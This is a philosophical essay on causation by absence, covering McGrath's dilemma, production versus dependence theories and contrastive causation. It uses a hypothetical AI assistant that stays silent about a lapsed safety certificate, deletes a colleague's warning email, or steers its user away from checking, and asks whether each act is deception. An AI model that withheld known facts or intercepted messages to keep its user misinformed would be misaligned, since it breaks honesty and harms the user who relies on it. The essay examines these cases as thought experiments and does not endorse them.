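# Causation by absence: which failures to act count as causes, and when an AI system's silence counts as deception

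## The problem: if one failure to act is a cause, why not all of them?

Causation by absence occurs when something that does not happen causes an outcome. People often say, for example, that crops failed because it did not rain, or that someone was late because the alarm clock did not ring. Philosophers disagree about whether such claims are ever literally true, and those who accept them disagree about which absences are causes. In their usual example, Alice goes away in hot weather, and her neighbour Barry promises to water her plant. He never does, and the plant dries up and dies. Most people would say that Barry's not watering the plant caused its death. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice or her plant, did not water it either, but hardly anyone would say that he caused its death.

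McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, uses Barry and Carlos to show how hard it is to say what distinguishes them. The obvious way to find out whether something was a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. The plant would have lived if Barry had watered it, but it would also have lived if Carlos had. Carlos was very unlikely to fly in and water it, but that doesn't affect the result, which depends only on what would have happened to the plant if he had.

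This section concerns actual causation, which holds between a particular event or absence and a particular outcome, unlike the general causation in "smoking causes cancer". Barry's and Carlos's omissions both pass the test of counterfactual dependence: the outcome would not have occurred without the candidate cause. David Hume defined causation in roughly this way in 1748. Lawyers call this the but-for test, which Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in injury cases. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis first applied the theory only to events and later extended it to absences, to cover cases such as a gardener whose failure to water the plants causes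 their death. Lewis's theory allows causation without dependence, but the puzzle about Carlos relies only on the theory's claim that dependence is enough for causation.

An absence is anything that does not happen or obtain, whether or not a person is involved, so a lack of rain is an absence. An omission is an absence that consists in an agent's not doing something. Calling something an omission here does not imply blame, so Carlos omitted to water the plant just as Barry did. According to McGrath, Barry's omission occurs if and only if no event of a certain type, a watering of the plant by Barry, occurs during the relevant period. She leaves open what kind of thing an omission is. It may not be an event, because events happen somewhere and it is hard to say where Barry's not watering the plant took place. But the puzzle arises if the sentence "Barry's not watering the plant caused its death"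 is true, whatever makes it true.

### McGrath's dilemma

From these two men McGrath draws a dilemma. Either no omission ever causes anything, or far more omissions are causes than common sense allows.

She argues that if Barry's omission caused the plant's death and Carlos's did not, Barry's case must have some causally relevant feature that Carlos's lacks. Barry promised to water the plant and was the obvious person to do it, but it is hard to see how either fact could affect the plant. The soil would have been just as dry if Barry had promised nothing and still stayed away. If there is no better candidate for the missing feature, then either everyone's failure to water the plant caused its death or no one's did.

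This argument assumes no particular theory of causation, so it does not settle which side of the dilemma to take, but particular theories do. If counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, Carlos's failure to act is a cause too. If only events are causes, and omissions are not events, Barry's failure to act is not a cause. It is also not a cause if causation is production, a connected process that runs from cause to effect, such as a transfer of energy, because no energy passed from Barry to the plant.

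Both positions imply that ordinary speakers are mistaken, and a philosopher who holds either one has to explain how they come to be wrong. If no omission is a cause, Alice is mistaken when she says that Barry's omission killed her plant, and so is nearly everyone who has ever said such a thing. If all the omissions are causes, she is mistaken about Carlos. McGrath points out that Alice would sincerely deny, if asked, that his omission was a cause, which goes further than leaving it unmentioned as irrelevant. McGrath takes neither side and gives causation by omission a normative component. In doing so she rejects the premise that the argument most depends on, that a promise cannot make a causal difference. That premise is probably the best place to start for anyone else who finds the dilemma too quick.

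Peter Menzies objected in a 2004 chapter, quoted in Baltimore's *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation* (2011), that Lewis's theory lets in too many causes. If one omission counts as a cause because the outcome depends on it, so do countless others that nobody would name. This is known as the problem of profligate causes. In Menzies's example, a gardener whose job is to water a plant fails to do so in sweltering weather. Later writers have mostly varied the bystander, who also fails to water the plant but was never responsible for it. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard use George Bush in *Cause by Omission and Norm* (2016), and Bernstein uses the Queen of England in *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions*.

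Menzies saw omissions as a worse case of a more general problem. A smoker would not have developed lung cancer if he had had no lungs, or if he had never been born, yet it sounds absurd to call his birth a cause of his cancer. Common sense treats the lungs and the birth as background conditions. Picking out one or a few of an outcome's many conditions as its causes is called causal selection, and a theory based on dependence has to address it even if it leaves absences aside. Omissions make the problem worse because the smoker's lungs at least took part in the disease, so there is some truth in the odd claim that they caused it. It is much less clear what part Carlos took in anything, and the list of people like him has no natural end.

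Henne and colleagues point out that the puzzle remains even if an effect can have more than one cause. If two friends had both promised to water the plant and neither did, both failures could be causes, and we would still have to explain why Bush's failure to water it is not.

### The plant as an equation

Much of the later debate uses structural equation models. A model of this kind is a set of variables with equations that give the value each variable would take if something from outside set the others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, model a case like Alice's with three variables, each of which is either 1 or 0. H is 1 if the weather is hot, W is 1 if the neighbour waters, and D is 1 if the plant dies. One equation connects them:

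D = H × (1 − W)

The plant dies if it is hot and the neighbour, the only person in the model so far, does not water it. In Alice's case it was hot and Barry did not water the plant, so H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The values on the right determine the value on the left, but not the reverse, so killing the plant with weedkiller would not heat the air. An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. If an intervention sets W to 1, D becomes 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The plant lives, so its death depended on Barry's omission. If an intervention instead sets H to 0 and leaves W at 0, D is again 0, so the death also depended on the heat.

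Halpern and Hitchcock argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that it isn't circular to explain causation with a model that already contains causal information, because the equations don't specify what caused what on any occasion. The plant's equation describes the results of possible interventions, so it holds just as well in a cool summer, or in a hot one in which Barry keeps his promise and the plant thrives. The modeller chooses the variables, but once they are chosen, the right equation is a matter of fact that one could in principle check.

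Now put Carlos into the model. Let S be 1 if he, the stranger, waters the plant:

D = H × (1 − W) × (1 − S)

Swapping W and S leaves the equation unchanged. Both variables are actually 0, and setting either to 1 saves the plant. An account of causation that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat Barry and Carlos alike. Adding a variable for the promise would not help. Promises move people to act, so the new variable would be upstream of W, and the plant's death would still depend on both W and S. Halpern and Hitchcock use the term "problem of isomorphism" for cases where patterns of dependence have the same form but different causal judgements seem right.

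Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a less crude definition than the but-for test, but it addresses a different problem from how to count Barry's failure to act as a cause and exclude Carlos's. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, so the shattering does not depend on her throw, although her throw plainly caused it. Under their definition, we check for dependence while holding other variables fixed, if necessary at values they did not actually have. If we hold fixed that Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and stays whole if she does not, which is enough to make her throw a cause.

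Such suppositions need a limit, or Billy's throw would also count as a cause, on the supposition that Suzy does not throw. Roughly, the candidate cause must still bring about the outcome under the supposition, even when we reset the steps between the cause and the outcome to what they actually were. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his rock never hit the bottle, and if Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock does not hit, the bottle does not break.

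Carlos's failure to water the plant still counts as a cause. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, plain dependence is sufficient, with no other variable held at an unusual value, so the definition keeps every cause that the but-for test finds and adds some that it misses. Halpern and Hitchcock call the world in which it is hot, Carlos waters and the plant lives a witness, meaning an altered world in which changing the candidate cause changes the outcome. Barry's omission has the same kind of witness. To distinguish the two omissions, Halpern and Hitchcock add to the equations a ranking of worlds by how normal they are.

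### The lapsed certificate

The missing thing can also be a piece of information. Imagine a user who is about to sign a contract with a supplier and believes that the supplier's safety certificate is valid. Her AI assistant knows that the certificate has lapsed. It says nothing, and she signs. Let P be 1 if the user held the false belief beforehand, let C be 1 if the assistant corrects it, and let F be 1 if the false belief remains when she signs:

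F = P × (1 − C)

This equation is the same as the plant's except for the letters. It holds only if the user would accept the correction, much as the plant's holds only if water would save the plant.

| H or P | W or C | D or F | The plant | The certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Hot, no watering: it dies | False belief, no correction: it remains |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Hot, watering: it lives | False belief, correction: it goes |
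| 0 | 0 | 0 | Cool, no watering: it lives | No false belief, so none remains |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Cool, watering: it lives | No false belief, so none remains |

The top row shows what actually happened in both stories, and the row below it is the witness for the omission. The assistant's silence passes the but-for test. So does the silence of the clerk who recorded the lapse, of the supplier's sales staff, and of a stranger on another continent who has never heard of the contract, since a call from him with the news would also have corrected the user. The assistant differs from the stranger because it knew about the lapse and was working for the user. The equation leaves out both of these facts, just as it leaves out Barry's promise.

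The assistant did not give the user her false belief, either. She already had it, and F stands only for her keeping it. Whether the assistant caused her to keep the belief by leaving it in place is the same question as the one about Barry.

A common definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. On that definition, whatever the assistant intended, it did not deceive the user by keeping quiet unless its silence was a cause of the user's false belief.

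Philosophers have given three main answers to which absences are causes. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore hold that absences cause nothing, and Phil Dowe and Ned Hall take a fairly similar view, granting omissions only a secondary kind of causal status. Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that every absence on which the outcome depends is a cause, including Carlos's. McGrath holds that only absences that depart from a norm are causes, so whether the assistant's silence was a cause depends on whether it ought to have spoken up.

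## First view: absences cause nothing

One answer to McGrath's dilemma is that neither Barry nor Carlos caused anything by staying away. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, defends this answer by appealing to physics. He asks whether, by not throwing a rock through the window across the road one morning, he caused the window not to break. A thrown rock would have carried momentum from his hand to the glass, but he threw nothing, so no momentum passed between them.

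Dowe and the philosopher Wesley Salmon built a theory of causation on this difference. It relies on conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total stays the same in a closed system. It also uses the notion of a world-line, which is the path of an object through space and time. The theory has two parts:

- A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
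- A causal interaction is an intersection of world-lines at which objects exchange a conserved quantity.

One event causes another only if a set of such processes and interactions links them. This is a precise version of the idea that causation is production. Barry's not watering the plant has no world-line and carries no energy, so it cannot be a cause or an effect.

### Quasi-causes and explanations

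Dowe still thinks there is something right in blaming Barry's omission for the death of the plant. He calls the relation between them quasi-causation and defines it in terms of the real thing. Someone's not doing A quasi-caused an outcome B if A did not occur, B did, and some event x meets two conditions:

- x caused B.
- If A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

In Alice's case, x is the hot weather. The heat dried out the plant, and water from Barry would have interfered with the drying, so his omission was a quasi-cause of the death. Dowe treats prevention similarly. Blowing up a terrorist's van prevents an attack because the explosion interacts with the plot, which would otherwise have led to the attack. Part of each definition describes real causation, and the rest describes causation that would have happened if things had gone differently.

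Carlos's omission meets the same conditions, since water from him would also have interfered with the drying. The definition of quasi-causation therefore lets in as many omissions as the but-for test does. Dowe accepts this, even though by his definition he quasi-caused a terrorist attack in London by failing to travel there and blow up the van.

Dowe denies that the oddity of such examples counts against him. He lists eight causal claims. In the first, a man causes a woman's death by holding her head under water. Later, a hospital refuses to pay for equipment and an elderly patient dies, and a man enjoying the view at a lookout notices too late that a small girl is slipping off the cliff. The last is the rock that Dowe didn't throw. He expects readers to accept the early claims and reject the later ones, although every theory he considers treats all eight alike. If so, intuition about a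 single case cannot refute one theory without also causing trouble for its rivals. He explains the differing reactions by what the people in the examples knew and intended and by their duties of care. Those who count omissions as causes usually give the same explanation, and Dowe points out that his side can give it too. The argument depends on his guess about readers' reactions, for which he gives no survey evidence.

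In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) reaches the same conclusion without relying on physics. She holds that causation is a relation between events. Suppose Smith fails to water her office plants and they die. Her not watering them is not an event, so it cannot have caused their death. Beebee still accepts that the plants died because Smith failed to water them. She follows David Lewis in holding that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. That information can include what the history lacks, which in this case is any watering by Smith. She thinks people call the omission a cause because they do not distinguish causing from explaining.

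On this account, Alice is wrong to say that Barry's omission killed her plant, but right to say that it died because he did not water it. Beebee has to say that the plant also died because Carlos did not water it, and that nobody mentions this because it is rarely worth mentioning. McGrath's point about Alice applies here too, since Alice would presumably reject the "because" sentence about Carlos, not just find it uninteresting.

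Beebee mainly argues that her opponents do no better, since they contradict common sense about Carlos just as she does about Barry. To match common sense in both cases, a theory would have to count an omission as a cause only if it is abnormal or violates some norm. Beebee admits that this fits the way people talk, but she thinks it would make causation depend on human standards. Two people who disagreed about whether a drug company should have foreseen a side effect would then disagree about whether its failure to warn caused the injuries, and no fact about the drug or the patients could settle the matter.

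Beebee also tries to draw the line without norms, by requiring that the missing event could easily have happened. In her example, a dog goes blind after its owner ignores an eye infection. This requirement might count the owner's neglect as a cause but not a stranger's, because the owner could more easily have taken the dog to the vet. But if this owner never looks after his dog, a visit to the vet is as remote a possibility for him as for the stranger, and people would still blame the blindness on his neglect. Beebee does not treat this case as decisive, because readers may not share her intuition. She puts more weight on the difficulty of setting a non-arbitrary threshold for how easily the missing event could have happened.

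If she is right, common sense about omissions gives no reason to prefer either side. But the view that absences cause nothing also limits which actions count as causes. In cases of double prevention, an action leads to an outcome by preventing something that would have prevented it. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, in his 2009 book *Causation and Responsibility*, accepts that double preventions are non-causal, along with omissions and preventions. Skow (2022) explains the reasoning in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*. A double prevention seems to pass through an omission, which would have to be the effect of one event and the cause of another. If omissions can be neither, no causal chain connects the two events. Moore bases legal and moral responsibility on causation, so he also has to explain responsibility for negligence. Schaffer (2012), in *Disconnection and Responsibility*, objects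 that this forces Moore to hold people responsible both for the harms they cause and for some that they don't.

### Hall's two concepts

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall uses double prevention to argue that both sides are talking about something real. Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, with Billy as her escort. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down. She never notices, and she bombs the target as planned. The bombing would not have happened without Billy's shot, so the shot passes the but-for test, even though nothing travelled from the dogfight to her plane.

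Hall argues that anyone who counts Billy's shot as a cause, on the ground that the bombing depends on it, must give up three attractive principles:

- **Locality.** A cause connects to its effect through an unbroken series of steps in space and time. No such series runs from Billy to Suzy's bombs. Adding the enemy's failures to approach and to fire does not help, because even if these failures have a location, it need not be anywhere that Suzy actually flew.
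- **Intrinsicness.** Whether one event in a process causes another depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, and on nothing elsewhere. Now suppose that the enemy pilot's base was about to call him home. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight could be exactly as before, but the bombing would no longer depend on the shot, because of what some people at a distant base intended.
- **Transitivity.** If one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. The enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him that morning. Without it he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot at, and without Billy's shot there would have been no bombing. It would follow that the enemy's alarm clock helped cause the bombing of his own side's target.

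Omissions conflict with the same principles. Hall keeps all the principles and divides causation into two concepts, production and dependence. Production is local, intrinsic and transitive, and it relates only events. Dependence is not local, intrinsic or transitive, and it can involve omissions, because saying that an omission caused something in this sense only says what would have happened otherwise. In most ordinary cases, production and dependence occur together. In the story of the bottle, however, Suzy's throw produces the shattering although the shattering does not depend on it, and in the story of the escort there is dependence without production.

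A production theorist can reply that dependence is then not causation. Hall partly agrees that production is the more central notion. People call Suzy's throw a cause without hesitation but are less sure about Billy's shot. Hall still keeps dependence as a kind of causation because it matters in explanation and decisions, and because he sees no other way to allow causation by omission. He admits that he has no independent argument for grouping the principles this way, and adopts the division as a working hypothesis.

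On Hall's proposal, Barry's omission caused the death of Alice's plant in one sense but not in the other. This is more charitable to Alice than Dowe's answer, but Carlos's omission caused the death in the same sense. Hall notices the problem himself. He says his typing depends on no meteorite having hit his house and on the President not having walked in to interrupt him. He calls such results unwelcome and sets the question aside.

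### The trigger

Production theorists can deny that Billy caused the bombing without much embarrassment. Schaffer found cases where the same denial is much harder to accept. In *Causation by Disconnection*, first published in 2000, he argues that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. His best-known example is a gun, and the argument goes like this:

1. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring.
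2. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way.
3. The spring uncoils, using energy it had already stored, and drives the striker into the cartridge. The powder explodes and propels the bullet.
4. The shooter's finger therefore supplies none of the energy that fires the bullet. It only removes what was preventing the spring from uncoiling.
5. If causation requires a process that carries energy or something similar from cause to effect, pulling the trigger did not cause the shot. Nor can the sear's absence fill the gap if absences cause nothing.
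6. But pulling the trigger did cause the shot, so causation does not require such a process.

The sear and the spring touch, so a little momentum may pass between them as the sear slides away, but that momentum doesn't fire the gun. A production theorist also can't dismiss the gun as an oddity of engineering. A bullet in the heart kills by stopping the heart from supplying the oxygen that kept the brain alive. Muscles contract when calcium moves aside a protein that was blocking the contraction, so even the shooter's finger bends by disconnection. In the 2012 paper, Schaffer objects that Moore must deny that beheading causes death.

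Dowe can accept all this. He already says that holding the drowned woman's head under water only quasi-caused her death, because it worked by keeping oxygen from her. He thinks we often can't tell causation from quasi-causation without knowing the detailed mechanism. Smoking, for example, might lead to heart disease by keeping some normal process from reaching certain cells, which would make it a quasi-cause. Because the two relations are hard to tell apart and equally useful for predicting, explaining and planning, Dowe thinks ordinary people have no reason to distinguish them. So when they say that a trigger pull caused a shot, he can take them to mean that it was either a cause or a quasi-cause.

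This reply is consistent, but it rules out more causes than it first seems to. Dowe's model of real causation is a thrown rock that breaks a window. If Schaffer is right about muscles, whatever made the thrower's arm move only quasi-caused the throw. The rock's flight still caused the window to break, but the thrower's decision did not. Most of what people do to one another also begins with moving muscles, so a definition of deception or murder that used "cause" in Dowe's strict sense would hardly ever apply. The definition would have to use "cause or quasi-cause" instead, and it would then no longer exclude Carlos.

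Moore's reply is more limited. He agrees that shooting someone through the heart is as bad as stabbing them there, but he holds that the shooter does not cause the death, just as Billy does not cause the bombing. He therefore calls some double preventions "near-causes" and counts near-causing a harm as morally worse than merely allowing it. Skow objects that Moore cannot define a near-cause. Without a definition, the term labels the double preventions that seem bad but does not explain why they are bad.

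The gun example is easier for Hall, because the gun's firing depends on the trigger pull and he counts dependence as a kind of causation. But it weakens his observation that people hesitate to call something a cause when the effect depends on it but is not produced by it. Hardly anyone hesitates over the trigger pull, so something other than the lack of production must explain why Billy's shot seems a doubtful cause.

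### Interrupting and blocking

Skow argues that interrupting double prevention, which stops a prevention already under way, is causation, and that blocking double prevention, which stops one before it begins, is not. While the gun is cocked, the sear is already holding back the spring, so pulling the trigger interrupts a prevention. In Skow's version of the bomber story, an enemy plane explodes because of a malfunction before it gets anywhere near the bomber. The enemy pilot had not yet prevented anything, so the malfunction only blocked a prevention that might have happened later.

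He tests it on other examples. If two pillars lean on each other and you push one away, the other falls, and you caused it to fall. The pillar you pushed was holding the other up at the time. Rain in April may keep a forest from burning in May, which leaves it standing for lightning to set alight in June. The rain is a double preventer, but it does not seem to have caused the June fire, and it blocked the May fire before that fire began.

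Skow also argues that three well-known arguments against counting double prevention as causation rule out only blocking. Two are Hall's arguments from locality and transitivity. Locality holds for the trigger pull because the sear touches the spring. Transitivity is at risk only when one event both starts a threat and leads to its being stopped before it can take effect, and a threat stopped that early has been blocked, not interrupted. The third argument, which Moore accepts, is that double prevention works through an omission. Skow denies that the trigger pull works this way. The sear stops pushing on the spring, which is a change and therefore an event. Failing to push is an omission, but it differs from stopping because something can fail to push without ever having pushed. If Skow is right, a production theorist can accept that trigger pulls cause shots and still deny that absences cause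 anything.

Skow's account is probably weakest on medical cases. On this account, switching off a life-support machine causes death because it interrupts something that was keeping the patient alive, but many people regard it as letting the patient die. Skow's possible answer is that the act may still be no worse than letting die if it only returns the patient to a condition in which it would have been permissible to leave them from the start. That answer separates the moral question from the causal one, and he had hoped to keep them together.

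Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018) instead defines production inside a causal model. Besides the equations, his models specify which values are defaults, the values a variable has unless something makes it take another. Any other value is deviant. In a simple network of neurons, staying dormant is the default and firing is deviant. One event produces another if an uninterrupted process of deviant values runs between them.

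Gallow points out that production, so defined, can change when the modeller adds or removes a variable that makes no real difference. This might happen with the gun. A model with variables only for the trigger, the spring and the bullet has a deviant value at every step, so the trigger pull produces the shot. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for whether something is blocking the spring, with "nothing is blocking it" as the default. The chain now has a default value in the middle, so the trigger pull no longer produces the shot, although the gun is the same. Gallow therefore weakens production just enough that leaving out inessential variables makes no difference, and calls the weakened relation causation. Production is then sufficient for causation but not necessary.

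This takes him some way from the strict view. It also makes the verdicts depend on which values count as defaults, and Gallow says that no theory of this kind is complete without an independent explanation of them. He assumes that neurons are dormant by default, which is reasonable enough, but the default for a person's belief is much less clear.

### Three ways to withhold a correction

Corrective evidence is information that would lead someone to give up a false belief. In the example of the lapsed certificate, the assistant could keep such evidence from the user in several ways. In each case, she signs the contract still believing the certificate is valid.

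In the first version, the assistant says nothing. In the second, a colleague notices the lapse and emails the user, but the assistant, which manages her inbox, deletes the message before she sees it. In the third, the user is about to look up the certificate in a public register when the assistant tells her, truthfully, that the supplier's office closes in ten minutes. She skips the check and signs.

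On the dependence view the assistant's behaviour causes the false belief to remain in all three. The equation from the previous section, F = P × (1 − C), covers the silence. For the deleted email, let M be 1 if the colleague sends the message and I be 1 if the assistant intercepts it. The user gets the correction only if M is 1 and I is 0, so C = M × (1 − I), which gives:

F = P × (1 − M × (1 − I))

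In the actual case, all three variables on the right equal 1, so F = 1 × (1 − 1 × 0) = 1. An intervention that sets I to 0 makes F = 1 × (1 − 1 × 1) = 0, which removes the false belief. For the remark, let R be 1 if the assistant makes it. The user checks only if the assistant doesn't make the remark, so C = 1 − R and F = P × R. Setting R to 0 again removes the false belief.

On a strict production view, the assistant does not cause the false belief to remain in any of these cases. The silence involves no process. When the assistant deletes the email, it interacts with the message, but nothing passes from the deletion to the user. She is in the same position as Suzy, who was unaware of a fight that took place elsewhere. The remark does reach the user, and it produces her decision to skip the check. But the only link between that decision and her continued belief in the certificate is a check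 that did not happen.

The remark about closing time does not change the user's belief about the certificate, but a different remark might have. If the assistant had said, truthfully, that the supplier had passed every inspection for ten years, the user might have become more confident that the certificate was valid. A production theorist could then call the remark a cause of her greater confidence.

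Skow's distinction separates the trigger from the distant dogfight, but it doesn't seem to help with the deleted email, which closely resembles a real case he takes from Moore. Judge Tally heard that the Skelton brothers were riding to another town to kill a man called Ross, and that someone had sent a telegram to warn him. Tally sent a telegram telling the operator not to deliver the warning. The operator obeyed, and the Skeltons killed Ross. For Skow this is blocking, because the warning had not yet held the Skeltons back when Tally stopped it. The email had not yet affected the user's belief either.

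| What the assistant does | Strict production | Dependence | Interrupting or blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Not a cause | Cause | Neither: it is an omission |
| Deletes the colleague's email | Not a cause | Cause | Blocking, so not a cause |
| Makes the true remark | Not a cause | Cause | Blocking, so not a cause |

The last entry would change if the user already doubted the certificate and had suspended her belief until she could check. A remark that ended her doubt would then interrupt what was holding her belief back, as the trigger does when it releases the spring. Nothing similar is true of the email, which she never saw.

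An employee who deleted the email to keep a manager uninformed plainly deceived her, while people could reasonably disagree about an employee who merely kept quiet. But if deception means intentionally causing a false belief, neither account of causation distinguishes the two employees. The strict production view implies that neither deceived her, because neither caused her belief. The dependence view counts both as causes, along with the stranger on another continent who could have telephoned.

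A production theorist can answer that the two cases still differ causally, because the assistant destroyed a message in one and did nothing in the other. Dowe's definitions include this difference, since they require a real interaction with the process that the agent stops for standard preventions but not for omissions. This seems to me the view's best reply, though it concerns what caused the loss of the message, not what caused the false belief.

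To use it, someone would have to redefine deception to cover interfering with a person's evidence as well as causing her beliefs. Deleting the email would then count as deception, but staying silent would not.

### Whether a lasting belief needs a cause

The verdict that the assistant caused nothing has another defense. The user formed her belief before the assistant did anything, perhaps when she saw last year's certificate. A belief, once formed, may persist until something changes it, as a parked car stays where it is. If so, it is a mistake to ask what caused her to go on believing, and only what first gave her the belief could have caused it.

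Skow's theory of events supports this reply. He distinguishes events, in which something changes or does something, from states, in which something is a certain way. On his view, only events can be causes or effects, so rain can cause the ground to become wet but not to be wet. Believing that a certificate is valid looks like a state, so an assistant could cause the user to acquire the belief but not to have it. Gallow's definition of production supports the same conclusion if we treat keeping a belief as the default, because no process made up entirely of deviant values could then end with the user keeping the belief. But Gallow's account of causation covers more than production, so this would not by itself show that the assistant didn't cause her to keep it.

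Hall treats persistence differently, counting the presence of the forest in June as an event or a collection of events. He thinks it natural to say that the forest is there partly because of the April rain. The rain stopped a threat to the forest, just as deleting the email stopped a threat to the user's belief, and in each case what was already there remained. In Hall's terms, the forest's survival depends on the rain, although the rain did not produce it. His causal history of the bombing likewise includes the persistence of the target until the bombs fell. If persistence is a process of this kind, the user's belief at noon helps to produce her belief at one o'clock. Her belief then has a cause at every moment, but on the production view the assistant is still not that cause.

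The reply also rules out too many causes. If nothing can cause a belief to persist, the assistant would not have caused the user's error even if it had deleted a hundred warnings and taken the public register offline. And the reply does not apply to her signing the contract, which was an event and depended on the assistant's behaviour in all three versions.

Counting it as deception when someone intentionally keeps another person in a false belief doesn't avoid the difficulty, because "keeps" is also a causal word. Deleting the email kept the user in her belief only in the sense that she would otherwise have lost it, and the stranger's silence kept her in it in the same sense.

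## Second view: every absence on which the outcome depends is a cause

Lewis accepted that Carlos's omission was a cause of the plant's death, along with everyone else's, because he thought it worse to deny that absences cause anything. He imagined a void, a region with nothing in it. Anyone thrown into it would soon die, and Lewis found it absurd to deny that the void would kill them, although nothing in it could act on a body. Schaffer, who takes the same view, raises a similar problem for production theories with his trigger example.

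Lewis then had to explain why nobody would say that Carlos killed the plant. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* quotes him as wanting to capture a "broad and nondiscriminatory concept of causation". People single out some causes because they are abnormal, under human control, or just what the speaker wants to talk about. Lewis thought this selection was a matter of conversation. People may leave a true sentence unsaid because it is irrelevant, misleading, or already known to everyone.

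He took this idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that hearers expect a speaker to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and interpret what she says accordingly. Suppose Alice comes home and asks what killed her plant. She already assumes that nobody in Australia was watering it, so hearing about Carlos is no use to her. If someone names him anyway, she will look for a reason, and may conclude that he had promised to help. The sentence about Carlos is then true but misleading.

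An equally obvious condition might be worth mentioning in a different conversation. Hilary Putnam imagined visitors from Venus who see a forest fire and blame it on the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. A forest ranger would never say that, but the oxygen is as necessary to the fire as the lightning is, and a Venusian may not have expected it.

### Pressing the speaker

When someone says something true but irrelevant, people can usually admit that it is true. Schaffer borrows Kierkegaard's example of a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!" His listeners think he is mad, but none of them denies that the earth is round. If Lewis is right, people should react the same way to the claim that Carlos's omission caused the death. They should find it pointless but, when pressed, concede that it is true.

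People don't seem to treat these claims as true but inappropriate to say. McGrath's Alice denies that Carlos's omission caused the death, and Schaffer finds the same with the forest fire, where rangers would deny that the oxygen caused it. Irrelevance might explain why they don't mention the oxygen, but it can't explain the denial, which on Lewis's view is just as irrelevant and also false. Withdrawing the misleading suggestion doesn't help either. Someone who says that a job candidate has excellent handwriting can make the remark harmless by adding that he doesn't mean she is a poor philosopher. But "Carlos's omission caused the death, though I don't mean that he had promised anything" sounds no better than before.

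A defender of Lewis can reply that "not" sometimes rejects a choice of words instead of a claim. "The water isn't hot, it's scalding" makes sense, although scalding water is hot. Perhaps Alice's denial is similar, and she only objects to the suggestion that Carlos was to blame. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, points out that this use of "not" works only in some grammatical constructions. "The water isn't hot, although it is scalding" sounds contradictory, but "Carlos's omission didn't cause the death, although it was a background condition" sounds fine. This suggests that the speaker is denying the causal claim itself.

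Kaiserman also reports an experiment in which Clarke and colleagues (2015) asked people about the causes of a traffic collision. Greta drives through a green light and hits Rachel, who isn't paying attention and has driven through a red one. If either had stopped, they would not have collided. Participants tended to agree that Rachel's driving into the intersection caused the collision and to disagree that Greta's did. Most still did not count Greta's driving as a cause when the experimenters changed the wording or made it plain that her driving also made a difference. The only instruction that had a significant effect was to consider the physics of the situation, which made participants much more likely to say that both drivers' actions were causes.

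Greta acted, so this isn't a test of omissions, but she resembles Carlos in that the outcome depended on her doing something ordinary. The repeated denials count against Lewis's explanation. The result of the physics instruction is harder to interpret. A defender of Lewis could say that the instruction removed the suggestion of blame and let people admit what they already knew, while an opponent could say that it changed what "cause" meant in the question.

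Schaffer complains that nobody on Lewis's side has worked out the conversational explanation in detail, and he admits that his own arguments are not decisive. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, reply to four of his arguments for making the truth of causal claims depend on context. Beller and Gerstenberg (2025) built a computational model of how people choose between "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference", and tested it in experiments. In the model, speakers simulate what would otherwise have happened to help determine which expressions are true, then reason about the conversation to choose which one to use. A model like this could explain why someone prefers a weaker word to "caused", but more would be needed to explain why people insist that "caused" is false.

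Lewis could also give up the conversational explanation and say that people are wrong about Carlos. John Stuart Mill said something close to this in the nineteenth century, calling the ordinary way of selecting causes capricious and unscientific. The theory of causation would survive, but it would no longer explain Alice's denial. The conversational explanation was attractive mainly because it explained her denial without calling her mistaken.

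### This rather than that

Schaffer instead makes the meaning of "cause" depend on context, and he thinks that what varies is a contrast. Imagine a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to "local". Did that cause the passengers to arrive? It did if the alternative was "broken", but not if it was "express", because then they would have arrived anyway. Schaffer concludes that causal claims have four places, two of which speakers usually leave unstated. In its simplest form, the test is:

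c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\* if, had c\* occurred, e\* would have occurred.

Barry's not watering the plant caused it to die rather than live when compared with giving it fresh water, but not when compared with giving it sea water, which would have killed it too. Stating the contrast improves on the bare phrase "Barry's omission", which doesn't specify what he would have done instead. But Carlos's omission passes the same test once someone states the contrast, so it is a cause as well.

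To exclude Carlos as a cause, Schaffer has to say that speakers do not normally think of his watering the plant as an alternative. He and Thomas Blanchard suggest that abnormal events make people think of alternatives and ordinary ones do not. Kaiserman objects that, without an alternative, the sentence "Carlos's omission caused the death" would be incomplete, and so neither true nor false. Its denial would be incomplete too, yet it seems plainly true. Schaffer acknowledges this problem in a footnote and says he cannot suggest a contrast that would make such a sentence false.

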